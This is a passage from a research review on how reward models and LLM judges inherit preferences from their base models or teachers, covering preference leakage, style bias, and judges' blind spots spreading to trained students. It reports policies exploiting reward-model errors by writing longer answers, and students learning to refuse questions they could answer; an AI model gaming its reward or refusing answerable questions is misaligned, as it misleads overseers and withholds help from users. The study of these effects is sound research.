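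These differences are relative, because even Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and had no agency words. One-word answers are also very different from the replies reward models normally score. An automated search for high-scoring replies of several tokens found similar patterns, but nobody has shown that a Llama-based reward model would prefer career advice that stresses independence over equally good advice that stresses family.

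### Tracing the preference to the base model

If a reward model's preference comes from its base model, the base model should show it before any reward-model training. Christian and colleagues measured the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to each word as an answer. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, with the same reversal for negative questions. This held for both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

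The team also expressed the difference between the two models as a reward, using the mathematics of reinforcement learning. Such training usually penalizes a policy for moving away from its starting model. For a single prompt, the standard objective, as *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) sets it out, is to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

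The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the policy $\pi$ matches the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and grows as they separate. A larger $\beta$ makes the penalty stronger. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the maximum occurs where the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ has the same value, $\lambda$, for every answer:

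$$r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta = \lambda$$

Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward instead gives

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

The last term is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it doesn't affect their order. The log ratio of the two models' probabilities is therefore a reward, up to scale and a constant. DPO relies on the same result, which is why its formula contains log ratios and no reward model. (In the first formula that Christian and colleagues give, β multiplies the reward instead of dividing it, so their implicit reward should have 1/β where they print β. The ranking is the same either way.)

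$\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can be any two language models. If $\pi$ is Llama and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is Gemma, the formula gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Nobody trained Llama that way, so this implicit reward describes how the two models differ. It is computed from the same probabilities as the earlier check.

The raw log ratio has a practical flaw. Suppose Llama gives a word a probability of 0.4 and Gemma gives it 0.1. The log ratio is log 4, or about 1.4. Now take a scrap of code with a probability of one in a trillion under Llama and one in a quintillion under Gemma. Its log ratio is about 13.8, so it would rank far above the word even though neither model would ever produce it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

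$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ is the probability under Gemma and $q$ the probability under Llama. The word now scores about 0.35 and the scrap of code almost exactly zero. To test the measure, the team trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared the copy with the original, using the prompt format from training, those ten words ranked highest.

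Of the 85,517 tokens scored in the comparison between Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B with Gemma 2 models from 2B to 27B. The gap generally grew with model size, though this may be partly because larger models put more of their probability on a single answer, which the weighting amplifies. Because the result holds across sizes, it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but it doesn't show what in the two companies' pretraining produced the difference.

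### How much preference data it takes to remove

The ten public reward models differ in developer, size and training recipe as well as base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, keeping the preference data and all settings the same. In one pair of runs, they used about 77,000 preference pairs from a collection by the developer Skywork and saved the models every 1,000 steps. The gap between the two models was widest at the first save, narrowed over the next few, and stabilized about a third of the way through training without closing. As the gap narrowed, each model moved toward the other. The Gemma-based model raised its score for "choice" and lowered it for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its score for "families" and lowered it for "accuracy".

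The team then varied the amount of data, using 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second collection. The source of the data made little difference, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the gap. A reward model built on a third base, Qwen2.5 3B, favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and its gap from the others didn't close at any amount tested.

A large gap also remained between a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. This evidence is limited because that team's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and may preserve its preferences too. The experimenters' own runs have a similar limitation because they used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. Training all the weights might move a reward model further from its base.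 The models in these runs were also small, with only 2B and 3B parameters.

Far fewer pairs can overturn a preference when they address it directly. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 pairs that favoured harmful advice. Before training, the model assigned the harmful answer a higher probability in 25% of 799 test pairs. A reward model trained on harmful medical advice scored the harmful answer higher in 88% of them, and one trained on harmful financial advice did so in 96%. Training on the medical pairs also changed the reward model's preferences about legal advice. The comparison is between probabilities before training and reward scores after it, but this difference in measurement is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

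The contrast probably arises because ordinary preference data seldom include a choice between love and freedom, so the reward model keeps the base model's associations. If so, a small targeted dataset could remove a known preference more efficiently than 100,000 general pairs, but it would not remove preferences that nobody had thought to look for.

The training method also affects whether inherited preferences survive. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave copies of Llama 3.1 8B partisan preferences of varying strength, then trained them further on survey answers split about evenly between Democratic and Republican views. Imitation training removed the preferences, while DPO left them nearly intact. This may be because DPO's loss measures each shift from a frozen reference copy, so when labels on a question are evenly split, the loss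 is lowest if the policy keeps the reference copy's preference. A reward model's Bradley-Terry loss has no such reference, so evenly split labels push the two answers' scores together and should weaken an inherited preference.

Training on the same preference data makes reward models with different bases score ordinary answers fairly similarly. *PoEM* (2026) tried to reproduce the scores of Skywork's 8B Llama-based reward model from those of other reward models. Five smaller Skywork models, built on Llama and Qwen bases and trained on the same preference data, together explained 87% of the variation in its scores among answers to the same prompt. Nine reward models from other groups explained 55%, though they were also generally weaker.

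The results also hint that reward models from the same base-model family produce similar policies. The researchers approximated the policy trained on the 8B model by blending policies trained on the five smaller ones. The best blend gave most of the weight to the policy from the 3B Llama-based model and the rest to the one from the 4B Qwen-based model. Quality doesn't explain the larger weight on the Llama-based model's policy, because *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, scores the Qwen-based model slightly higher, at 75.5 against 74.7.

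### Preferences for a particular model's style

A reward model might also inherit a preference for its base model's writing. Malik and colleagues had reward models with different bases rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. They then compared how different reward models ranked the same language model's answers, as in the column contrast for judges. Reward models built on Tulu (a Llama derivative from the Allen Institute for AI), Llama and Qwen each ranked answers from their own base or its close relatives slightly higher than reward models with other bases did. This difference remained among reward models trained on the same data. Training on preference pairs that included Tulu's answers also raised the ranking of Tulu's answers.

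Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured style without relying on who wrote an answer. They took 4,800 answers from 24 language models and calculated the probability, per byte of text, that each of ten reference models assigned to each answer. From each figure they subtracted the median for the other nine models. A high result means the answer is unusually typical of that model, not just predictable in general. They then calculated the correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, between these results and the scores of five reward models.

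| Reward model | Base | Style of Qwen2.5 7B | Style of Llama 3.1 8B | Style of Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Skywork 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Skywork 8B | Qwen3 8B | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Skywork 0.6B | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| OpenAssistant | DeBERTa | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.13 |

The average strength of the correlations across all ten styles was about 0.1, but all five reward models had their highest correlation with the style of Qwen2.5 7B, which was not the base of any of them. The two 8B Skywork models shared a training pipeline but had different bases, and their correlations were nearly the same. The smallest Skywork model had a slightly negative correlation, −0.05, with the style of its own base. These results are evidence against the idea that reward models simply favour the style of their base. Fein and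 colleagues suspect that the cause is the preference data, which contain a lot of text from popular model families. Answers typical of Qwen2.5 7B may also have been better on average, which the analysis can't rule out because it has no independent measure of quality.

The style preference was hard to remove. The team could reduce a bias involving length, hedging or answer position by finding one direction in the reward model's internal activations that tracked the feature and subtracting it. They consider style, like sycophancy, too entangled with other signals for this method.

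### Does matching lineages help training?

Malik and colleagues report a practical reason for starting the reward model and the policy from the same model. They used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned to imitate example answers, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. They also tested the reward models without training the policy, by having each one pick the best of 16 answers from the same Tulu model. The table leaves out three deliberately poor reward models and two built on a later version of Tulu. Those last two brought the policy's average to 59.8 and 59.9.

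| Base of reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8–60.0 | 48.0–53.6 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 71.9–72.9 | 55.7–56.4 | 54.5–55.8 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

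The Llama-based reward models were the best at picking answers but among the worst at training the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a leading reward model's recipe to their own model instead of using the finished reward model.

How far this supports keeping lineages together depends on what "lineage" means. Tulu and Llama Instruct both descend from Llama 3.1 8B Base, so they share their pretraining and differ only in post-training. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the pretraining differences that Christian and colleagues found. It included no reward model built on Gemma or Qwen, because PPO is awkward to run when the policy and reward model use different tokenizers. The evidence against mismatched reward models also comes from only three such models, all used with one policy.

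The cause is uncertain too. Unfamiliarity with Tulu's writing probably doesn't explain it, because the Llama-based reward models did best at choosing among Tulu's own answers. The trouble seems to start once training moves the policy away from those answers, which would fit a policy exploiting the reward model's errors. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) supports this explanation. Its developers trained one policy with reward models from 7B to 72B and concluded that a reward model's vulnerability to such exploitation mattered more than its benchmark score. With the 7B reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers.

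A difference in the scale of the scores could have the same effect. In the formula for the trained policy, doubling every reward is the same as halving $\beta$, so a reward model with widely spread scores weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a lower $\beta$ and the gap remained, but a higher $\beta$ would have tested this explanation better.

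Even if matching does help, it can amplify the shared base's preferences. By the same formula, the trained policy's probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so a preference of the shared base enters through both the starting policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the reward, $r$. Suppose the starting policy is three times as likely to answer "Love" as "Freedom", and the reward model's inherited preference doubles that ratio. The trained policy would then be six times as likely to answer "Love" as "Freedom". A reward model from a different base might leave the ratio unchanged or reduce it. Christian and colleagues trained no policy on their reward models, so their experiments don't test this prediction.

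## Judges favour students trained on a related model's text

A model can come to resemble a judge by imitating text that the judge or a related model wrote, even if it shares none of the judge's weights. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges overrate students trained this way. Three models served as both teachers and judges: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The team fine-tuned two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, separately on each set of answers, producing three students from each base model. They used pretrained-only versions because instruction-tuned ones might already have imitated some other model.

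Students with the same base then competed in pairs on 500 questions from Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2.0, and all three teachers judged every pair of answers. Two Mistral students differ only in which model wrote their training text, so if GPT-4o and Gemini each favour their own student, the text is the likely reason.

### The preference leakage score

Take students A and B, taught by models $a$ and $b$. Let $w_{A,a}$ be the share of contests that A wins when its own teacher judges, and $w_{A,b}$ the share it wins when B's teacher judges. With $m_A$ as the average of the two, and $m_B$ the same for B, the preference leakage score is

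$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{A,a} - m_A}{m_A} + \frac{w_{B,b} - m_B}{m_B}\right)$$

Suppose A wins 60% of contests under its related judge and 40% under the other. Its average is 50%, and 60% is a fifth more than that, so the first fraction is 20%. If the judges allow no ties, B also wins 60% under its own related judge and 40% under the other, so the whole score is 20%. If the two judges gave each student the same win rate, the score would be zero, however far ahead one student was.

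On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student 55.1% of the wins against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave the same student only 36.8%, so each judge favoured its own student. The score for this pair is 18.4%. The table averages both benchmarks and includes pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the team added later.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
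| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Repeating the experiment changed the scores by about a point. Rewording the judges' instructions changed them more, raising one Arena-Hard score from 28.7% to 38.7%, so small differences between conditions are weak evidence.

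The size of the score also depends on how a benchmark treats ties. Arena-Hard allows them and AlpacaEval doesn't. Ties lower every win rate, so the same gap between judges becomes a larger fraction of the average. This raises scores on Arena-Hard, which are usually higher than on AlpacaEval. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to harder questions or a different mix of them. Counting each tie as half a win, using the raw results in the paper's first version, lowers the Arena-Hard score for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 17.7%, about the same as on AlpacaEval. For the Qwen students, the score falls from 37.1% to 25.6%, still above AlpacaEval's 18.6%.

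### Which judge is biased?

The score compares judges with each other, not with the true quality of the answers. When GPT-4o and Gemini are 18 points apart, either judge could be biased, or both could be, as in the 2024 experiments on news summaries.

Three human annotators compared the Mistral students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions, and the majority preferred GPT-4o's student to Gemini's 53% of the time. On the same questions, GPT-4o preferred its own student 58.4% of the time, close to the human figure, while Gemini preferred GPT-4o's student only 40.2% of the time. Gemini differed even more from the annotators when its student was compared with Llama's. The annotators preferred Gemini's student 64% of the time, and Gemini preferred it 82.9% of the time. With only 100 questions, the human percentages could be off by about ten points either way, so this comparison clearly shows favouritism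 only in Gemini.

GPT-4o and Llama scored near zero as a pair because both judges preferred GPT-4o's student by a similar margin. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its Mistral student 61.6% of the wins against Llama's, and Llama gave the same student 60.3%. This does not fit a simple account of lineage, in which every judge favours its own student and every pair scores well above zero. The annotators gave GPT-4o's student 62% on their smaller sample, so the judges may have been right.

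Li and colleagues at first suggested another explanation, that GPT-4 favours Llama models and that this preference extends to Llama's students and cancels out the leakage. The human comparison doesn't support this. On those 100 questions, GPT-4o gave Llama's student 32.2% of the wins, while people gave it 38%. It seems more likely that Llama simply shows little favouritism of this kind as a judge. Its score with Claude is also near zero, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues found no family preference in Llama judges either. If so, a shared history makes bias possible, but how much bias results depends on the judge.

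### How leakage changes with distance

The team varied which model wrote the training text and which model judged, to see how closely related the two have to be. They tested only Mistral students and only the GPT and Gemini families.

| Who wrote the students' training text | Who judged | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | The same two models | 23.6% |
| Earlier Mistral students of those two, answering the original prompts | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.3% |
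| Earlier Mistral students of those two, answering different prompts | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro | 2.8% |

The second and third rows add a generation. A Mistral student trained on GPT-4o's text wrote a new training set, and a fresh copy of Mistral learned from that. This final model was not trained on any of GPT-4o's text, yet GPT-4o favoured it nearly as much as a direct student. On AlpacaEval alone, the second-generation students scored higher (20.7% and 26.3%) than the first generation (18.4%). A 7B model can evidently learn whatever the judges respond to and pass it on at least once. Two generations are too few to show whether it would persist over many.

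Replacing the judge with another model from its family reduced leakage much more than adding a generation did. This result is relevant to predecessors because GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both older than GPT-4o, were judging students trained on their successor's text. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed almost no favouritism, which Li and colleagues attribute to differences in architecture and training data. Their weakness as judges could also explain it, since both were much weaker and frequent guessing pushes the score towards zero whatever a judge's preferences are. Measuring each judge's accuracy on the same answers would help to separate the two explanations.

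Leakage also rose with the share of the training set that came from the related model. The team mixed the teacher's answers with human-written text, or with text from many other models, while keeping the total at 30,000 examples. They found no threshold below which leakage disappeared.

Student size made less difference. Within a model family, leakage mostly fell as students got larger, for example from 26.8% for a 1B Llama student to 23.4% for an 8B one. The team suggests that a small model picks up repeated surface features, such as formatting, more readily than anything deeper. Before comparing sizes within a family, the team had concluded in the paper's first version that larger students cause more leakage, because the Qwen students had higher scores than the smaller Mistral ones.

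### What the judges respond to

If surface features cause leakage, removing them should reduce it. The team had Qwen3 8B rewrite the students' answers to neutralise style (such as tone and sentence rhythm), format or wording without changing the meaning. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5, which was no longer available.

| Answers | GPT and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
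| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Style neutralised | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
| Format neutralised | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Wording neutralised | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

Style and format matter more than the choice of words. Consistent with this, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tried to identify a student's teacher from the student's output and found that overlapping phrases were unreliable, but that students did copy their teachers' habitual sequences of parts of speech.

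The rewriting experiment lacks a control in which Qwen3 8B rewrites the answers without being told to remove a particular feature. Any rewrite by Qwen3 8B will make two answers sound more like Qwen and more like each other, which could account for part of the drop in every row. The control would show how much. For Llama and Gemini, more than three quarters of the leakage remained after each rewrite, so the judges are also responding to something else in those answers.

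Leakage also varied with the type of question. In the first version's breakdown, it was lowest for mathematics, at 7.7%, and highest for programming, at 31.4%, with writing at 21.0%. The low figure for mathematics is unsurprising, since its answers are plainly right or wrong. The judges read the programming answers without running the code, and such answers usually include layout, comments and explanation as well. This may explain why leakage was high for programming even though tests can check code.

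A judge doesn't seem to need to recognise its own student to favour it. When shown two answers and asked which came from its own student, GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, about the same as guessing. Gemini was right 44.2% of the time and Llama 29.8%. After training on labelled examples, a small language model called BERT identified the right student out of three 82.4% of the time, against 33% by chance.

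The two tests aren't equivalent, because BERT was trained on thousands of labelled answers and the judges were given none. Llama's score of 29.8% is also so far below chance that it must be able to tell the two students apart but is swapping their names. So the results fit poorly with the self-recognition explanation of favouritism, but they don't show that the judges can't tell the students apart.

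A detector could still help an auditor. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes one that compares a student with an earlier checkpoint of the same model and looks for the candidate teacher whose text has become relatively more probable under the student. It identified the true teacher for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The paper tests it on students with a single teacher in the last stage of training, a simpler setup than pipelines like Olmo 3's.

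### Attempts to correct the judge

To test the remedies, Li and colleagues switched to human-labelled comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge and models such as Vicuna and Alpaca as its students. They measured error bias, which is the rate at which the judge wrongly picks the student's answer minus the rate at which it wrongly rejects it. If the judge picks the student's answer in 30 of 100 cases where people preferred the other answer, and rejects it in 12 of 100 cases where people preferred the student's, the error bias is 18 points. This is algebraically the same as Wataoka and colleagues' measure of self-preference.

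| Remedy | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge against self-preference | 18.3 |
| Reasoning step by step before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| Auto-calibration | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

Auto-calibration estimates one overall bias from a held-out set of comparisons and shifts all the judge's later verdicts by that amount. Contextual calibration estimates the bias from held-out comparisons similar to the one being judged, so the correction can differ between a coding question and a request for a poem. Leakage varied a lot by question type, so it makes sense that contextual calibration did better, but this doesn't explain why auto-calibration did worse than no correction.

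The drop to 7.3 is large, but error bias can fall without the judge becoming more accurate. In the example above, a judge that wrongly picked the student 21 times and wrongly rejected it 21 times would have an error bias of zero and as many mistakes as before. Li and colleagues don't report accuracy alongside error bias. It is also not entirely clear what the test measured, because the paper's main text describes comparisons in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4, while its appendix says GPT-4 itself wrote the other answer. If it did, the result mixes self-preference with preference leakage.

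Paraphrasing had no effect here, even though Qwen's rewrites had considerably reduced leakage in the earlier experiment. The two experiments used different judges, students and measures, so it's hard to say which result would hold for a new judge.

Other teams avoid related judges instead of correcting for their bias. *CoEval* (2026) excludes judges from the same vendor as the model under test. That rule would still let GPT-4o judge a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers, which is the case Li and colleagues studied. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) closes this gap by excluding judges from the teacher's family as well as the student's. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) uses one judge to supervise training and another to evaluate the result, but acknowledges that this doesn't separate what the judges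 learned in pretraining.

### Evidence from newer models and known answers

The main teachers and judges in *Preference Leakage* date from 2024, and the one test with current judges found no consistent leakage. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write feedback for trainee dental hygienists and fine-tuned two small models, Granite 4.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 examples. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then scored the students' answers to 200 new scenarios on seven measures. If Claude favoured students of its predecessor, its scores for both students should have risen relative to GPT's as the training set grew, but no measure showed this. On correctness, for example, the gap between the judges widened by 0.109 for the Qwen student and narrowed by 0.053 for the Granite one.

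This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the design can only detect a bias that grows with the training set, and a student may well learn most of its teacher's style from the first 1,000 examples. No dental expert graded the answers, so the study also can't show whether either judge was right.

Questions with known answers avoid that problem. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much more often pairs of models fail the same questions than the questions' difficulty would predict, with extra weight on easy questions. Across 18 models from six families, judges over-endorsed answers more when the models that gave them shared more of the judges' failures, with a correlation of about 0.5. So a related judge can overrate answers even where style shouldn't count. But this could be the effect that Roytburg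 and colleagues isolated, in which a judge accepts a mistake because it would make the same one. The study also doesn't separate training on another model's text from other sources of similarity.

### Text, labels and examples

Most of these results concern imitation. Li and colleagues also tried two other ways of passing on a teacher's influence, again with Mistral students and with GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers and judges.

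| What the student received | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's answers, to imitate | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| The teacher's choices between answers, through DPO | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Four of the teacher's answers, as examples in the prompt | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

For the DPO students, Li and colleagues first trained Mistral on human-written answers, then had GPT-4o or Gemini choose between two answers to each prompt. They attribute the lower score to training on pairs, which tends to cause less memorisation than imitation does. A simpler reason is that imitation trains the student on hundreds of the teacher's words for every prompt, while DPO uses only the teacher's choice between two answers.

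The 5.2% figure comes from one pair of judges and one base model, and it measures only whether each judge favours the student it labelled for, not what else the student learned from the labels. It therefore doesn't show that a judge's labels are nearly harmless. Fixed pairs of answers also limit what a student can learn from a judge. If neither answer has the formatting that Gemini favours, Gemini's choice can't reward it, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy may eventually produce an answer that has it.

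## What a model learns from the judge that scores it

The most direct way to see what a policy learns from its judge is to change only the judge, or its verdicts, and compare the resulting policies. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) made such comparisons across 814 training runs. They found that a judge's mistakes about a whole kind of question spread to new questions of that kind, while its knowledge of individual answers hardly spreads.

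### How twelve verdicts removed a category

The students in these runs, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, learned to answer short factual questions from memory or reply "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if the judge rejected it, while "I don't know" scored 0.5. Answering therefore had a higher expected score only if the judge was more than 50% likely to accept the answer. Each run trained the student with GRPO for 120 steps, usually on 750 questions, and tested it on about 750 others.

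The judge read a question and an answer, estimated the probability that the answer was correct, and accepted the answer if that probability was above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, a Qwen3.5 9B judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained students' answers, many of them wrong, and its students learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only about 35% of answers. For Llama's answers this required a threshold of 0.98, so the judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic despite giving it a probability of 0.96.

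GRPO doesn't cancel this kind of severity, because the threshold turns a small difference in probability into opposite verdicts, while the reward for "I don't know" stays at 0.5.

Seventeen of the training questions asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia. Llama answered twelve of them correctly, and the strict Qwen judge rejected eleven of those twelve answers. Yue and Vance then tested the trained model on former states that had not appeared in training. Before training, it had given the right capital for 187 of these states. After training, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of those 187, but for only 1% of present-day states. Training hadn't erased the answers, because when they blocked the phrase "I don't know", the model gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

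Some of this loss comes from strictness alone. Students trained with the answer key plus random rejections, and matched to the judge's students on overall abstention rate, refused 54% of the questions about former-state capitals for Llama and 18% for Qwen. The real judge's students refused 98% and 82%.

Yue and Vance took the judge out of training to show that the rest depended on the twelve answers. They copied a strict Mistral judge's rejections onto the training questions and changed only the verdicts on those twelve.

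| Correct training answers rejected, out of twelve | New former-state capitals refused by Llama | New former-state capitals refused by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

A second version of this experiment gives stronger evidence because its grader was much less strict. The grader copied the Qwen judge's rejections at a threshold where the judge accepts as many answers as the answer key does. Llama refused to answer 5% of the new questions about capitals of former states when all twelve answers were accepted, and 90% when all twelve were rejected. The students abstained on only 6–8% of test questions overall, so general caution can't explain the change.

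Real judges at this looser threshold had weaker and less stable effects. Llama students of the Qwen and Mistral judges refused 42% and 38% of the former-state capitals on average, compared with 4–5% after random rejections. But individual runs ranged from 10% to 68% with the Qwen judge and from 24% to 67% with the Mistral judge. With the Gemma and OLMo judges, the losses were 3% and 7%.

The student also distinguished more sharply between former and present-day states than the judge did. At the strict threshold, the OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The Llama student it trained refused to answer 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. The reward for "I don't know" may explain this, because answering still earns more than abstaining when the judge accepts 54% of correct answers,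 but not when it accepts only 16%. If so, a student with no rewarded option to abstain might follow its judge's preference less sharply.

Ordinary monitoring would miss the loss. Out of every 100 new questions, the strict judges' students refused 25.5 that they had known how to answer, and students trained with random rejections refused 26.6. But the judges' students concentrated their refusals in the categories their judges accepted least. Yue and Vance found a second such category, questions about which country something is in. Of the country questions that Llama had answered correctly and consistently before training, the judges' students refused 83%. Students trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

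The judge and student don't have to be related for this to happen. Four judges from different developers removed 89–98% of Llama's capitals of former states and 53–82% of Qwen's. Qwen lost less than Llama under every judge, including the Qwen judge. A predecessor with such a blind spot could therefore pass it to its successor just by judging it, whatever else the two share.

It isn't clear how far the result extends beyond short factual answers. Yue and Vance tried one refusal task with open-ended answers, but the judges' rejections didn't cluster into categories, so there was no blind spot to pass on. Their main runs also used low-rank adaptation and a penalty that kept the students close to their starting weights.

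### Why knowledge and isolated mistakes stay behind

Yue and Vance found that students trained by judges that knew the answers did not clearly do better than a simple rule, which needs no training, at choosing which of their own answers to trust. For the rule, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained student and abstained on the questions where those answers agreed least, abstaining as often overall as the trained student did. On a scale where answering everything correctly earns 100, students trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule. Students of Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge, scored 0.3 above it, and students of a judge that could see the reference answer scored 1.0 above it, but neither gain was clearly different from zero. After allowing for answers that change in any training run, the graders' knowledge corrected about one new answer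 in a hundred.

Isolated grading mistakes didn't spread either. In one set of runs, the grader accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a hash function, which scrambles text into an arbitrary number and so left no pattern for a model to learn. After training, the grader accepted 83–85% of the students' wrong answers to training questions but only 35–36% of their wrong answers to new questions, as expected by chance.

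Yue and Vance compared several kinds of grading error on one scale by dividing each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions.

| What the grader did | Share of the effect that reached new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers picked by a hash | 0.01 |
| Accepted wrong answers that other judges rejected | 0.09 |
| Rejected correct answers as a strict judge does | 0.17–0.27 |
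| Accepted long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejected correct answers on certain visible kinds of question | 0.77–0.87 |

The student answers new questions without access to the judge. It can use its own confidence, the kind of question and the form of its answers, all of which a judge can shape. In the formula for a judge's score, the error on a particular answer, $e$, mostly affects only that answer, while a bonus or penalty for a recognisable feature, $b\,f(y)$, can affect answers to other questions. This is good evidence that stylistic preferences can carry over too, since style is visible in every answer. In the same experiments, rewarding long answers made students write longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

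A preference about form isn't always harmful. After training with the OLMo judge, Llama wrote answers twice as long on one dataset and correctly answered a third of the questions it used to get wrong. Students can also learn when to abstain without a judge. Yue and Vance also rewarded each student for giving the answer that most of its own samples from before training agreed on. These students scored, on average, within 0.2 points of those trained with the answer key, and they refused only 9–11% of the questions about former-state capitals that they had known how to answer.

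### When changing the judge made little difference

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, found much smaller differences between judges. They trained a policy, Qwen2.5 32B, to follow open-ended instructions, and a judge marked whether each answer passed each item of a rubric. They repeated the training with three judges, keeping the questions, rubrics, starting policy and settings the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the finished policies.

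| Judge during training | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

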